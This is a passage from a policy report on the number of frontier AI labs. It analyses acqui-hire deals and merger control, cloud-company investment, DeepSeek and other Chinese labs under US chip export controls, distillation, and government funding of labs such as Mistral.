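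Only Inflection's departure reduced the number of frontier labs, and only on the compute tests. Adept and Character.AI had never trained a model near 10²⁵ FLOP, so they count as companies that were founded but never entered the frontier. Inflection still passes both of the looser compute tests for the end of 2025, because those tests are based on past training runs, regardless of who still works there.

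The people who left continued to build models. Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI, and his division released its own large language model in August 2025. Noam Shazeer of Character.AI became one of the technical leaders of Google's Gemini, which strengthened a lab already at the frontier. Suleyman's team might eventually make Microsoft a new frontier lab, though no Microsoft model was within ten points of the best in June 2026.

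A lab can also give up on frontier models without a deal. Aleph Alpha, a German start-up that investors had promoted as Europe's answer to OpenAI, stopped competing on large general models in 2024 and turned to software for companies and governments. If a regulator had blocked the three American deals, the companies might have stayed separate but still stopped building frontier models.

### How a licence-and-hire deal works

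Microsoft's deal with Inflection had five parts:

- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff.
- It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, which left Inflection free to license the same technology to others.
- It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
- It enlarged an existing line of credit to Inflection.
- It agreed to lend some of the engineers back for a time, so that Inflection could keep operating.

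Microsoft could have tried to hire the same people without paying their employer. California would not have enforced a non-compete agreement against them, but Inflection could still have sued over trade secrets or over the founders taking the whole team with them. Microsoft told the CMA that it wanted the licence so its new staff could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. The payment also let the founders leave without leaving their investors, whose backing they might need again, with heavy losses.

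This structure can avoid the usual merger review. American companies must notify the government before most acquisitions worth more than $133.9 million, according to Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With "acqui-hiring" In The Tech Sector*. The rule covers purchases of voting shares or assets. Non-exclusive licences generally do not count as assets, though exclusive ones can, and the authorities have not traditionally treated employees as assets.

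A deal that escapes notification can still be illegal. The Clayton Act, the main US merger law, forbids any acquisition of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition, whatever its size. David Wong argues in the *Yale Law Journal* that a start-up's staff can be assets under this law, according to The National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust*. But ordinary hiring could then count as a merger too. A payment to the old employer would be a sensible dividing line, because a company that simply offers better salaries pays that employer nothing.

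The table lists the best-known later deals of this general type.

| Date | Start-up | Larger company | Reported sum | Who moved | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2025 | Scale AI, training data | Meta | $14.3bn for a 49% non-voting stake | the chief executive and a small group | a smaller company |
| Jul 2025 | Windsurf, coding tools | Google | $2.4bn | the chief executive, a co-founder and several researchers | another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest within days |
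| Dec 2025 | Groq, AI chips | Nvidia | $17bn to $20bn | the founder and other executives | a cloud business that was raising $350m in August 2026 |
| Jan 2026 | Hume AI, voice models | Google | undisclosed | the chief executive and about seven engineers | a supplier of voice technology |

None of these four companies was training large general-purpose models to compete with OpenAI, so the deals did not directly change the number of frontier labs. They could still affect it through suppliers, because labs that want an alternative to Nvidia's chips for running trained models now have a less independent option in Groq.

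### What the authorities did

The CMA decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger. A merger under British law requires two "enterprises" to cease to be distinct, and an enterprise can be a whole company or part of a business's activities. Microsoft argued that it had only hired individuals, who each chose whether to accept, and that Inflection kept Pi and all its technology. The CMA replied that AI models go out of date quickly unless people keep developing them, so the team was the core of the business. It pointed out that Microsoft had made the job offers only after securing the waiver of legal claims, and that Inflection then needed its former engineers' help.

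The CMA considers that acquiring an experienced team can count as a merger, even without a licence. To review the deal, it also needed the combined businesses to supply at least 25% of a UK market. It calculated their share of visits to chatbot websites as 60% to 70%, counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's because it believed Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Inflection's Pi contributed at most 5%, so a buyer without a popular chatbot might have escaped review.

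The CMA nevertheless cleared the deal. Rivals did not regard Pi as a serious threat and could easily have copied its friendly manner. The potential business customers the CMA consulted did not find Inflection's models more attractive than established ones. These are reasonable grounds for a competition authority, which protects customers from higher prices and worse products and does not try to preserve the number of organisations that know how to train a large model. Inflection mattered more to that number than its share of web traffic suggests.

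The European Commission also considered the deal a merger but could not review it. The EU's highest court ruled in September 2024 that national authorities could not refer a deal to the Commission unless they had the power to review it themselves, and the countries that had referred this one withdrew their requests. Mondaq reports that the Commission has since encouraged member states to refer such deals where their own laws allow it.

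Neither the FTC nor the US Justice Department has publicly announced a court case against any of the deals in the two tables, but both have looked into some of them. The FTC asked questions about the Inflection and Adept deals in 2024, and Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the Justice Department was examining Google's deal with Character.AI. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was looking closely at such deals and might issue guidance. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division called them a "red flag".

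Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq is the most serious test of how merger law applies to such deals. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia a formal demand for information, according to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq*. Its unnamed sources said the department might find no wrongdoing or might fine Nvidia, but would probably not undo the deal. Nvidia says the law protects the right of inventors and workers to pursue their dreams.

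A fine would be unlikely to deter anyone. The maximum penalty for failing to notify a merger was $53,088 a day in 2025, so a year's delay would cost about $19 million, or roughly 0.1% of what Nvidia reportedly agreed to pay. The Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026) describes a $12 million penalty against two other companies as a sign that the agencies still take filing rules seriously. A stronger remedy is hard to design once the staff have moved, because a court can cancel a licence but cannot order engineers to return to their old jobs. Review before the deal therefore matters more here than in the purchase of a factory, which a court can order the new owner to sell.

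### Would stricter merger control mean more labs?

Strict merger control reduces the number of labs that leave the market if a lab that cannot sell itself finds another way to continue. It can also reduce the number of labs founded, because investors are less willing to fund a risky company if they cannot recover some of their money by selling it when it fails.

Suppose a new lab needs $1 billion and has a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth $8 billion. That chance is worth $800 million, so investors refuse. If there is also a three-in-ten chance of selling the team for $1 billion after a failure, the expected value rises to $1.1 billion and they invest. A ban on all such sales would prevent the lab from being founded. A ban only on sales to the leading labs would do less harm. If the next-best buyer offered $800 million, the expected value would be $1.04 billion and investors would still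 fund the lab.

The best-known evidence that acquisitions can eliminate rivals comes from the drug industry. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) followed about 16,000 drug projects and found that acquired projects were 23.4% less likely to continue in development if they overlapped with the buyer's own drugs than if they did not. Buyers made an estimated 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions to shut down a future competitor, and these purchases clustered just below the size at which companies had to notify the government.

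The comparison is convincing because researchers can tell from a drug's target and mechanism whether it competes with another, but it applies only partly to AI. A patent can stop others from developing an abandoned drug, while anyone with enough chips can build another chatbot. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also seem to have wanted the researchers for their work, although FTC Commissioner Mark Meador worries that companies may hire talent to keep it from rivals. The finding about notification applies more directly, since AI companies also seem to use licence-and-hire deals to avoid review.

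Large acquisitions might also discourage new companies. *Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020) examined software acquisitions of more than $500 million by Google and Facebook between 2006 and 2018. In the three years after an acquisition, venture investment in similar start-ups fell by more than 40% relative to the rest of the software industry, and the number of investments fell by more than 20%. The authors suggest that customers hesitate to try a newcomer's product if they expect a big platform to buy the newcomer and add its features anyway.

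That study covers only a handful of purchases, which may have happened just as a fashionable type of product was peaking. *Big Tech Platform Acquisitions of Start-ups and Venture Capital Funding for Innovation* (Prado and Bauer, 2022) looked at nearly 400 purchases by five large technology companies and found that funding for similar start-ups instead rose after a purchase, although the increase faded within a few quarters.

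The strongest evidence that investors need a way to sell comes from changes in takeover law. *Venture Capital Investments and Merger and Acquisition Activity Around the World* (Phillips and Zhdanov) found that venture investment increased after countries made takeovers easier, and decreased in US states that made them harder. Law changes are better evidence than a correlation between investment and acquisitions, because a booming industry can attract investors and buyers at the same time. But these laws mostly concerned takeovers that a company's managers opposed, and very few of the start-ups in the data needed billions of dollars before they had a product.

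Frontier AI offers no clean test of how these deals affect investment. Investors put billions into neolabs after the deals of 2024, so the deals did not scare them away, but the success of OpenAI and Anthropic probably attracted far more money than the prospect of a modest rescue did. Investors in Inflection and Adept reportedly got back little more than they had put in, while Character.AI's did much better. SSI is valued at $32 billion, so its investors are betting on a huge success, and a sale like Inflection's would return about 2% of that valuation. The possibility of a sale matters more for labs with lower valuations.

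The evidence favours merger control that depends on who the buyer is. American law already has a version of this for failing companies, which can sell to a competitor if they have looked properly for another buyer. In 2026 the FTC objected when a struggling Ohio hospital, Fairfield, planned to join the state's largest health system. Fairfield searched again and found a partner with no hospital in the area. The law could similarly require a failing lab to approach companies outside the frontier before selling to one of the leaders. Such a rule would have constrained Google's deal with Character.AI more than Amazon's with Adept. But it would work only if licence-and-hire deals counted as mergers, and researchers could still refuse to work for the buyer that regulators preferred.

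Ordinary mergers between frontier labs would be much easier to police, because the companies would have to notify regulators. An anonymous forum post, *AGI companies merging within next 2-3 years inevitable?*, predicted that the cost of computing power would force the leading labs to merge until only two or three remained. One reply argued that labs might instead stop expanding for a while, or become successful enough to pay for their own systems. The reply has been closer to the truth so far. The biggest merger, between xAI and SpaceX, combined a lab with a rocket company rather than another lab.

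### Cloud companies as backers

Investment by a cloud company can keep a lab alive without a merger. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) studied three such partnerships, using confidential documents the companies had to provide. By then, Microsoft had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion into Anthropic. Few other investors would have supplied so much, and the labs also received discounts on computing power.

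As a condition of the investment, the labs had to spend a large part of the money on the investor's cloud services, and that money came back to the investor as sales, as with Nvidia's stakes in the neolabs.

The FTC's staff also found that cloud partners had, to varying degrees, consultation rights, some control over the labs, and exclusive or preferential terms. These partners could see technical and financial information that other companies could not, and all three were developing their own models. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a lab to change suppliers, and that cloud companies might give other developers less access to chips. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The FTC published the report in the last days of the Biden administration, and Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called its later significance uncertain.

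The CMA spent 15 months examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI before deciding in March 2025 that it could not investigate the partnership as a merger. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to much of OpenAI's technology, but the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal* (2025) reports that the CMA concluded Microsoft had not moved from material influence to actual control. In January 2025, during the inquiry, Microsoft agreed to stop being OpenAI's only cloud supplier in return for the first chance to provide new capacity. It gave up that right in October, when OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

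OpenAI and Anthropic can bargain with their investors and suppliers because they have been successful. Anthropic has had both Amazon and Google as investors and suppliers since 2023, so neither could easily dictate terms, and OpenAI now buys from several companies. Weaker labs have fewer choices. Vipra and Korinek listed Microsoft and Nvidia as Inflection's big technology investors in 2023, and Microsoft was also Inflection's lender when it hired the lab's team. Such an investor knows a lab's finances and technology better than an outside buyer does, which gives it an advantage if the lab runs out of money.

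A ban on investment by cloud companies would probably have reduced the number of frontier labs, since Anthropic might not have survived its early years without money from Amazon and Google. Limits on exclusivity and on the use of a lab's confidential information would leave that money available and make it easier for the lab to find a second backer. Cloud companies might invest somewhat less on those terms, but Amazon and Google each invested billions in Anthropic knowing that it also worked with the other.

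## DeepSeek and other Chinese labs: entry under export controls

Anthropic got money and chips from Amazon and Google, but Chinese labs have had to compete without the best American chips since October 2022, when the United States began restricting their sale to China. Four of these labs nevertheless had models within 12 ECI points of the best model in June 2026, a gap of less than a year's progress at the frontier. The best known, DeepSeek, started with chips that its parent company had bought before the restrictions.

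### A hedge fund with 10,000 chips

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund controlled by Liang Wenfeng, used AI to choose its investments. Baptista (2025), in *High-Flyer, the AI quant fund behind China's DeepSeek*, reported that the fund opened a cluster of 1,100 Nvidia A100 chips in 2020 and finished a second, with about 10,000, a year later. The US government banned sales of the A100 to China in September 2022. Ma (2025), in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*, says DeepSeek began as a hobby, so Liang does not seem to have been preparing for a ban.

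High-Flyer set up DeepSeek in 2023 as a separate group to pursue human-level AI. The fund paid for it from its own research budget and shared its chips, according to The Edge Singapore. 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) put the price of starting a large-model company at 50 million yuan, about $7 million, plus 10 million yuan for each training run. Many Chinese founders had access to that much money but not to the chips. The journalist Lily Yu wrote that High-Flyer was the only company outside the technology giants that had 10,000 A100s. Liang told her publication in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips.

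### What DeepSeek's models cost

DeepSeek released V3, the model that brought it close to the American labs, in December 2024. Its technical report gives the cost of the training run as $5.6 million, based on 2.79 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a little under two months. R1, the reasoning model that alarmed investors a month later, was built from V3 with only another $294,000 of computing time.

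The V3 report states that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments. Many accounts omit this, and Caproasia still describes the model as reportedly built with $6 million. High-Flyer's two A100 clusters, which do not include the H800s that DeepSeek used for V3, cost 1.2 billion yuan (about $165 million), about 30 times the cost of the V3 run. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. That estimate depends on the firm's uncertain count of their chips, but even a quarter of it would be far more than a start-up could raise by showing investors a $6 million budget.

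DeepSeek trained V3 with about an eleventh of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B, and V3 did better on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report. V3 activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. A company that copied these methods could save money on its final training run, but it would still have to pay for the staff and experiments needed to use them.

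By 2026 DeepSeek did need outside money. It raised more than $7.4 billion that June at a valuation above $50 billion, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup*, and Liang supplied about $3 billion of it. Most investors had to accept a five-year lock-up and no voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). A Chinese state fund invested about $150 million on better terms.

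Anthropic had raised $65 billion a month before DeepSeek closed its $7.4 billion round. An analyst in Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* (2026) argues that DeepSeek has no reason to match American budgets while it cannot buy the hardware. On this view, the chip controls also explain part of the funding gap.

### The rest of the Chinese field

The table lists DeepSeek with five other Chinese developers. The last column repeats the ECI gaps given earlier, where there is a score.

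| Company | Models | Main sources of money | Stock listing | ECI gap, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | profits from online shopping and cloud services | New York since 2014, Hong Kong since 2019 | 8.1 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM | venture and state-linked funds, then about $560m from its listing | Hong Kong, January 2026 | 8.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi | venture investors and Alibaba, including a $500m round at the end of 2025 | unlisted in early 2026 | 9.9 |
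| DeepSeek | V3, R1, V4 | High-Flyer, then $7.4bn from Liang and others | unlisted in early 2026 | 11.6 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax M series | venture investors, then about $620m from its listing | Hong Kong, January 2026 | – |
| Xiaomi | MiMo | profits from phones, appliances and cars | Hong Kong since 2018 | – |

Alibaba and Xiaomi can pay for models with income from their other businesses, much as Google and Meta do. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Zhipu and MiniMax had no such income and went public while still making heavy losses. The money raised would have covered about eleven months of Zhipu's spending at its 2025 rate, and about a year and a half of MiniMax's.

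The field of Chinese labs has grown since DeepSeek's success. CAISI (2025), the US government's centre for testing AI models, rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, three years after export controls took effect. CAISI took the release as a sign that more companies were joining China's leading AI developers.

### The controls, from 2022 to late 2026

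The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued its first broad rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The rule required companies to get a licence to send China advanced chips, computers containing them or the equipment to make them. Its limits on chips applied only to those that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, which it could sell in China without a licence.

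The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) closed that gap by dropping the test of connection speed. The rule instead rated chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The main limit was 4,800, and an H100 or H800 scores about 15,800. The rule also required licences for Chinese companies' purchases abroad and for shipments to about 40 countries. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,400, which made it poor for training, but its fast memory made it good for running finished models.

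In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) added limits on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and on more chip-making tools. The limits targeted China's own chip industry.

The Biden administration's last rule, the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, would have applied worldwide. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes its three tiers. Close allies could import chips freely, most other countries faced a cap of about 50,000 advanced chips unless buyers met strict security standards, and China and other adversaries could import almost none. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2025) gives 15 May as the deadline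 for complying with most of the rule. The Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce it.

US policy on Nvidia's weaker chips then changed several times. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China, which stopped sales. It relented in July and in August agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in return for 15% of the revenue, but Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

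In December Trump approved sales of the H200 to China. The chip has the same TPP as the H100 but much more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law in January. BIS used to presume it would refuse licences for such chips, but it now decides case by case if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory speed is limited. Sales to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips first. A separate 25% tariff applies when the chips pass through the United States, as Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still cannot be sold to China.

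The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, extends the controls to rented computing power. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Framework. It is not a ban on rented capacity, because BIS will consider applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

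The new threshold is low, since 750 H100s running at 40% of their peak would need 100 days to perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about three-quarters of what DeepSeek used for V3. A lab could perhaps rent less than the limit from each of several unconnected data centres, which would help it run experiments and serve customers but not carry out one large training run.

### How chip controls could keep labs from the frontier

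A lab with few chips can still train a large model, but training takes longer. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s, running at 40% of their peak speed, would take about three months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. They would take more than twelve years to match the estimated training compute of xAI's Grok 4. The controls therefore matter much less to a lab that wants to pass the lower compute threshold than to one that wants the best model.

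Controls also make each training run more expensive. Smugglers charge for their risk, a lab that rents computing power abroad must move its data and staff to fit the contract, and engineers have to rewrite software for Chinese chips. If these expenses doubled the yearly fixed cost of competing, the number of labs the market can support would fall by about 30% under the earlier formula, √(S/F).

The chip shortage may harm experiments most, because a lab that must also serve customers will often cut experiments first. Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that meeting customers' demand took up most of his team's resources. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years below 20%. Liang had complained about the embargo before DeepSeek was famous. Both men had some incentive to emphasise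 the shortage, since it excuses weaker results and supports appeals for more chips, but their complaints are consistent with the independent estimates of China's compute.

### How much computing power China has

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That share excludes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a broader figure of about 10% of all AI compute since 2022, based on customs records and Chinese production, compared with 72% for the United States.

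Smuggling probably explains much of the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Its range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the low end is close to what court cases and press investigations document. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone. There is also a suspicious gap in trade records, with China recording $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 and Malaysia recording only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

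If 660,000 H100-equivalents is a third of China's total, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and every other Chinese developer were sharing about two million. OpenAI alone was using 1.74 million at the time.

Rented capacity could change that comparison, but nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much there is. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to nine million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is all the capacity left after American labs' use, so it is a very unlikely maximum. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's computing power by the end of 2026. Renting this way was legal for four years because the controls covered shipments of chips but not who used them afterwards.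 The November rule could therefore reduce China's supply by more than any measure since 2023, provided data centre operators check who owns their customers.

Domestic chips have only partly made up for the loss of American ones. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, after the H20 restrictions. DeepSeek's V4 runs on Huawei chips. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 the figure could be about 1% if Huawei cannot get foreign memory, which the December 2024 rule restricted.

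That forecast bears on the main argument against the controls, that they defeat themselves by pushing China to build its own chip industry. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported that officials who supported H200 sales hoped access to American chips would slow that effort. The Institute for Progress replies that the limits on chip-making equipment keep Huawei from meeting demand, and that Beijing will create customers for Huawei whatever Washington sells. Chinese regulators considered making H200 buyers show that they were also investing in Chinese chips, which supports the second point. China may still become self-sufficient, but on these figures it won't do so soon enough to give a Chinese lab a frontier-sized cluster before 2028.

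In the meantime, state support can keep labs in business. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) found that leading Chinese developers were covering heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. This support does more to maintain the number of labs than to help any one of them advance, because it spreads a limited supply of chips over more companies.

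### How far behind the Chinese labs are

Estimates of the gap for recent models range from about four to eight months. Epoch AI put the lag of the best open models at four months in May 2026. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it trailed the frontier by about eight months.

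Whether a Chinese lab counts as a frontier lab depends on which estimate of its lag is used. At a growth rate of 14 ECI points a year, a four-month lag is about five points, which is within the seven-point band used earlier to define the frontier, while an eight-month lag is about nine points, which is outside it. Alibaba, the closest Chinese developer in June 2026, was about seven months behind.

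These figures measure different things. Epoch AI's four months is for the best open model from any country, while CAISI's figure is for one Chinese company. A lag also doesn't measure how many customers a lab can serve. The British figure covers only one field, and results there vary by model. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models. By September, according to the House committees, an American lab had judged Zhipu's latest open model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks, five months after Mythos. That lab competes with Zhipu, but CAISI's parent agency also called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open model so far.

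Zhipu's progress is evidence against the view that export controls decide which labs survive. It has been on the Entity List, a US blacklist of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply, since January 2025, yet it was still second among Chinese developers in June 2026.

The controls have probably kept Chinese labs from taking the lead without reducing the number close behind. China would have very little compute for a training run at the leaders' scale. But Chinese labs also had far less capital, and American labs had started earlier, so export controls cannot explain the whole gap. Caputo warned in 2025 that chip limits would constrain labs less if gains came from new methods rather than ever larger training runs. DeepSeek's R1 fits that argument, although American labs have since put enormous amounts of compute into the same kind of reasoning training.

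### Why open weights and distillation produce followers

All six companies in the table have published model weights, which anyone with enough hardware can download and improve, as the makers of Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Hundreds of companies can build on one release, but they start from a model that is months behind the best.

Distillation has a similar effect without the original developer's consent. A company sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The answers can include worked reasoning and examples of how to use software tools, which are expensive to produce by hand. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude.

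If each of those exchanges had produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V3. Distillation on that scale cannot replace the main training run. It helps most in the later stages, where a small number of good examples can change how a model behaves. It also lets a lab skip some of the experiments that are hardest to run when chips are short.

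A lab that distills an American model also has to wait for its release. If collecting the model's answers, training on them and publishing the result takes four months, the frontier will have advanced almost five points by then. More distillation means more labs trailing the frontier by about that much, and a lab can surpass the model it distills only by adding something of its own. DeepSeek has contributed its own training methods, so copying alone is a poor explanation of its success. The House committees nonetheless conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on American models.

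Cheap followers could even reduce the number of labs at the frontier if they took enough revenue from the leaders. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. At that price difference, the 60% would account for only about 5% of what customers spent. OpenRouter's records leave out companies that run open models on their own machines. Cheap models threaten the leaders more by limiting what they can charge for simple work.

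### US policy on distillation and open models

By mid-November 2026, the US administration had condemned distillation by Chinese AI developers but had taken no punitive action against any of them over it. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese companies of stealing from American labs on an industrial scale. A House bill introduced that month would direct the government to identify offenders and consider sanctioning them or adding them to the Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Kratsios's office said in July that Moonshot may have run a covert distillation platform and trained on chips it was not allowed to have.

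The labs have done more themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information to detect distillers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes Anthropic's new limits on editing a conversation's history. Such edits help outsiders extract Claude's reasoning. These defences could lengthen the followers' lag, but a lab that sells access to its model must still show customers its answers.

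The government has gone further in restricting the use of Chinese open models. An order made public in October bans DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported in November that officials were also discussing a rule requiring companies such as Airbnb to name the Chinese models they use. Two days later the House committees recommended banning all Chinese models from federal systems and contracts. Private companies can still download these models, but The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* suggests that the threat of future rules may deter many of them. Cursor has told Congress that it may phase out Chinese models, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

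A full ban would hurt young American companies most. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* describes a survey, cited in July by the start-up investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. These founders would have to pay more for American models, and the largest labs would gain customers. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions, even though OpenAI had signed an open letter against regulating open models. American open-weight developers such as Reflection and Thinking Machines would also gain, but first they would have to match the Chinese models they replaced.

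The House committees also want a national programme to support American open models, with public computing power and lawful access to frontier models for training (in effect, authorised distillation). Uren considers the proposal much better than more restrictions, because companies choose Chinese models for their price and flexibility and will keep doing so until someone offers an alternative. If the programme worked, it would add American labs to the group a few months behind the frontier. The leading labs would have to let competitors use their models for training, either voluntarily or because the government required it.

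## Public money and public contracts: governments as backers and customers

The House committees' plan for open models would give American labs public computing power they could not otherwise afford. Governments also buy shares in labs and pay to use their models. They can withdraw that support, as the US government did in 2026 when it barred Anthropic from military work.

### Mistral and Ineffable

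Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, joined Mistral's €105 million first funding round in June 2023, two months after the company's founding. President Emmanuel Macron has promoted Mistral ever since as Europe's own way into an industry that American and Chinese companies dominate, according to ABC Color's *El grupo francés de IA Mistral consigue 3.000 millones de euros* (2026).

Mistral's later rounds were far larger. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, paid €1.3 billion for 11% of the company in 2025. In September 2026 Mistral raised another €3 billion (about $3.5 billion) at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026). Samsung led the round with the investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up with private investors. Mint's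 *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet* lists the state of Luxembourg among the new shareholders. The public share of the round is unclear, but with Samsung as a lead investor, Mistral could probably have raised a large sum without public money.

Political support may help Mistral more by bringing in customers. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, is counting on business from European governments that fear relying on American and Chinese AI. The US gave them a new reason for that fear in June 2026, when its Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's two most advanced models. Mistral expects its annual recurring revenue to pass $1 billion this year. A government that buys from Mistral for independence will accept a somewhat weaker model, so such demand can keep a lab in business even if it never catches up with the leaders.

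The new money would pay for less than a tenth of a typical one-gigawatt data centre, which costs $38 billion. Mistral has also borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris and committed €1.2 billion to one in Sweden. Mensch told the Financial Times that the round would give Mistral about as much compute as the Chinese labs have, ITPro reported. That goal is realistic, and meeting it would put Mistral among the followers.

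The British government's Sovereign AI fund joined the $1.1 billion seed round of Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's London start-up, before the company had a product. FutureSearch calls the fund's presence alongside Sequoia, Nvidia and Google surprising but gives no figure for its stake. The government has set aside up to £500 million (about $670 million) for all of Sovereign AI's work, so the fund is unlikely to have supplied most of the round.

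Private investors evidently wanted to back Silver, so the fund probably did more to tie Ineffable to Britain than to create it. Google already owns Britain's best-known AI lab, DeepMind. But a small shareholding does not normally let a government block a sale, and it would do even less to stop a licence-and-hire deal. If the government wants to keep an independent lab in the country, a right to veto such deals would help more than a larger stake.

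### American research computers

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models that their universities can't afford. In 2023 the task force that designed it proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot in January 2024, using government supercomputers and donations from companies. Nvidia promised $30 million of computing and software, and Microsoft $20 million of cloud credits. The pilot has supported hundreds of research teams. In September 2025 the foundation invited bids to run a permanent operations centre. It would pay up to $35 million over five years, which is what Reflection AI pays SpaceX for about a week of computing.

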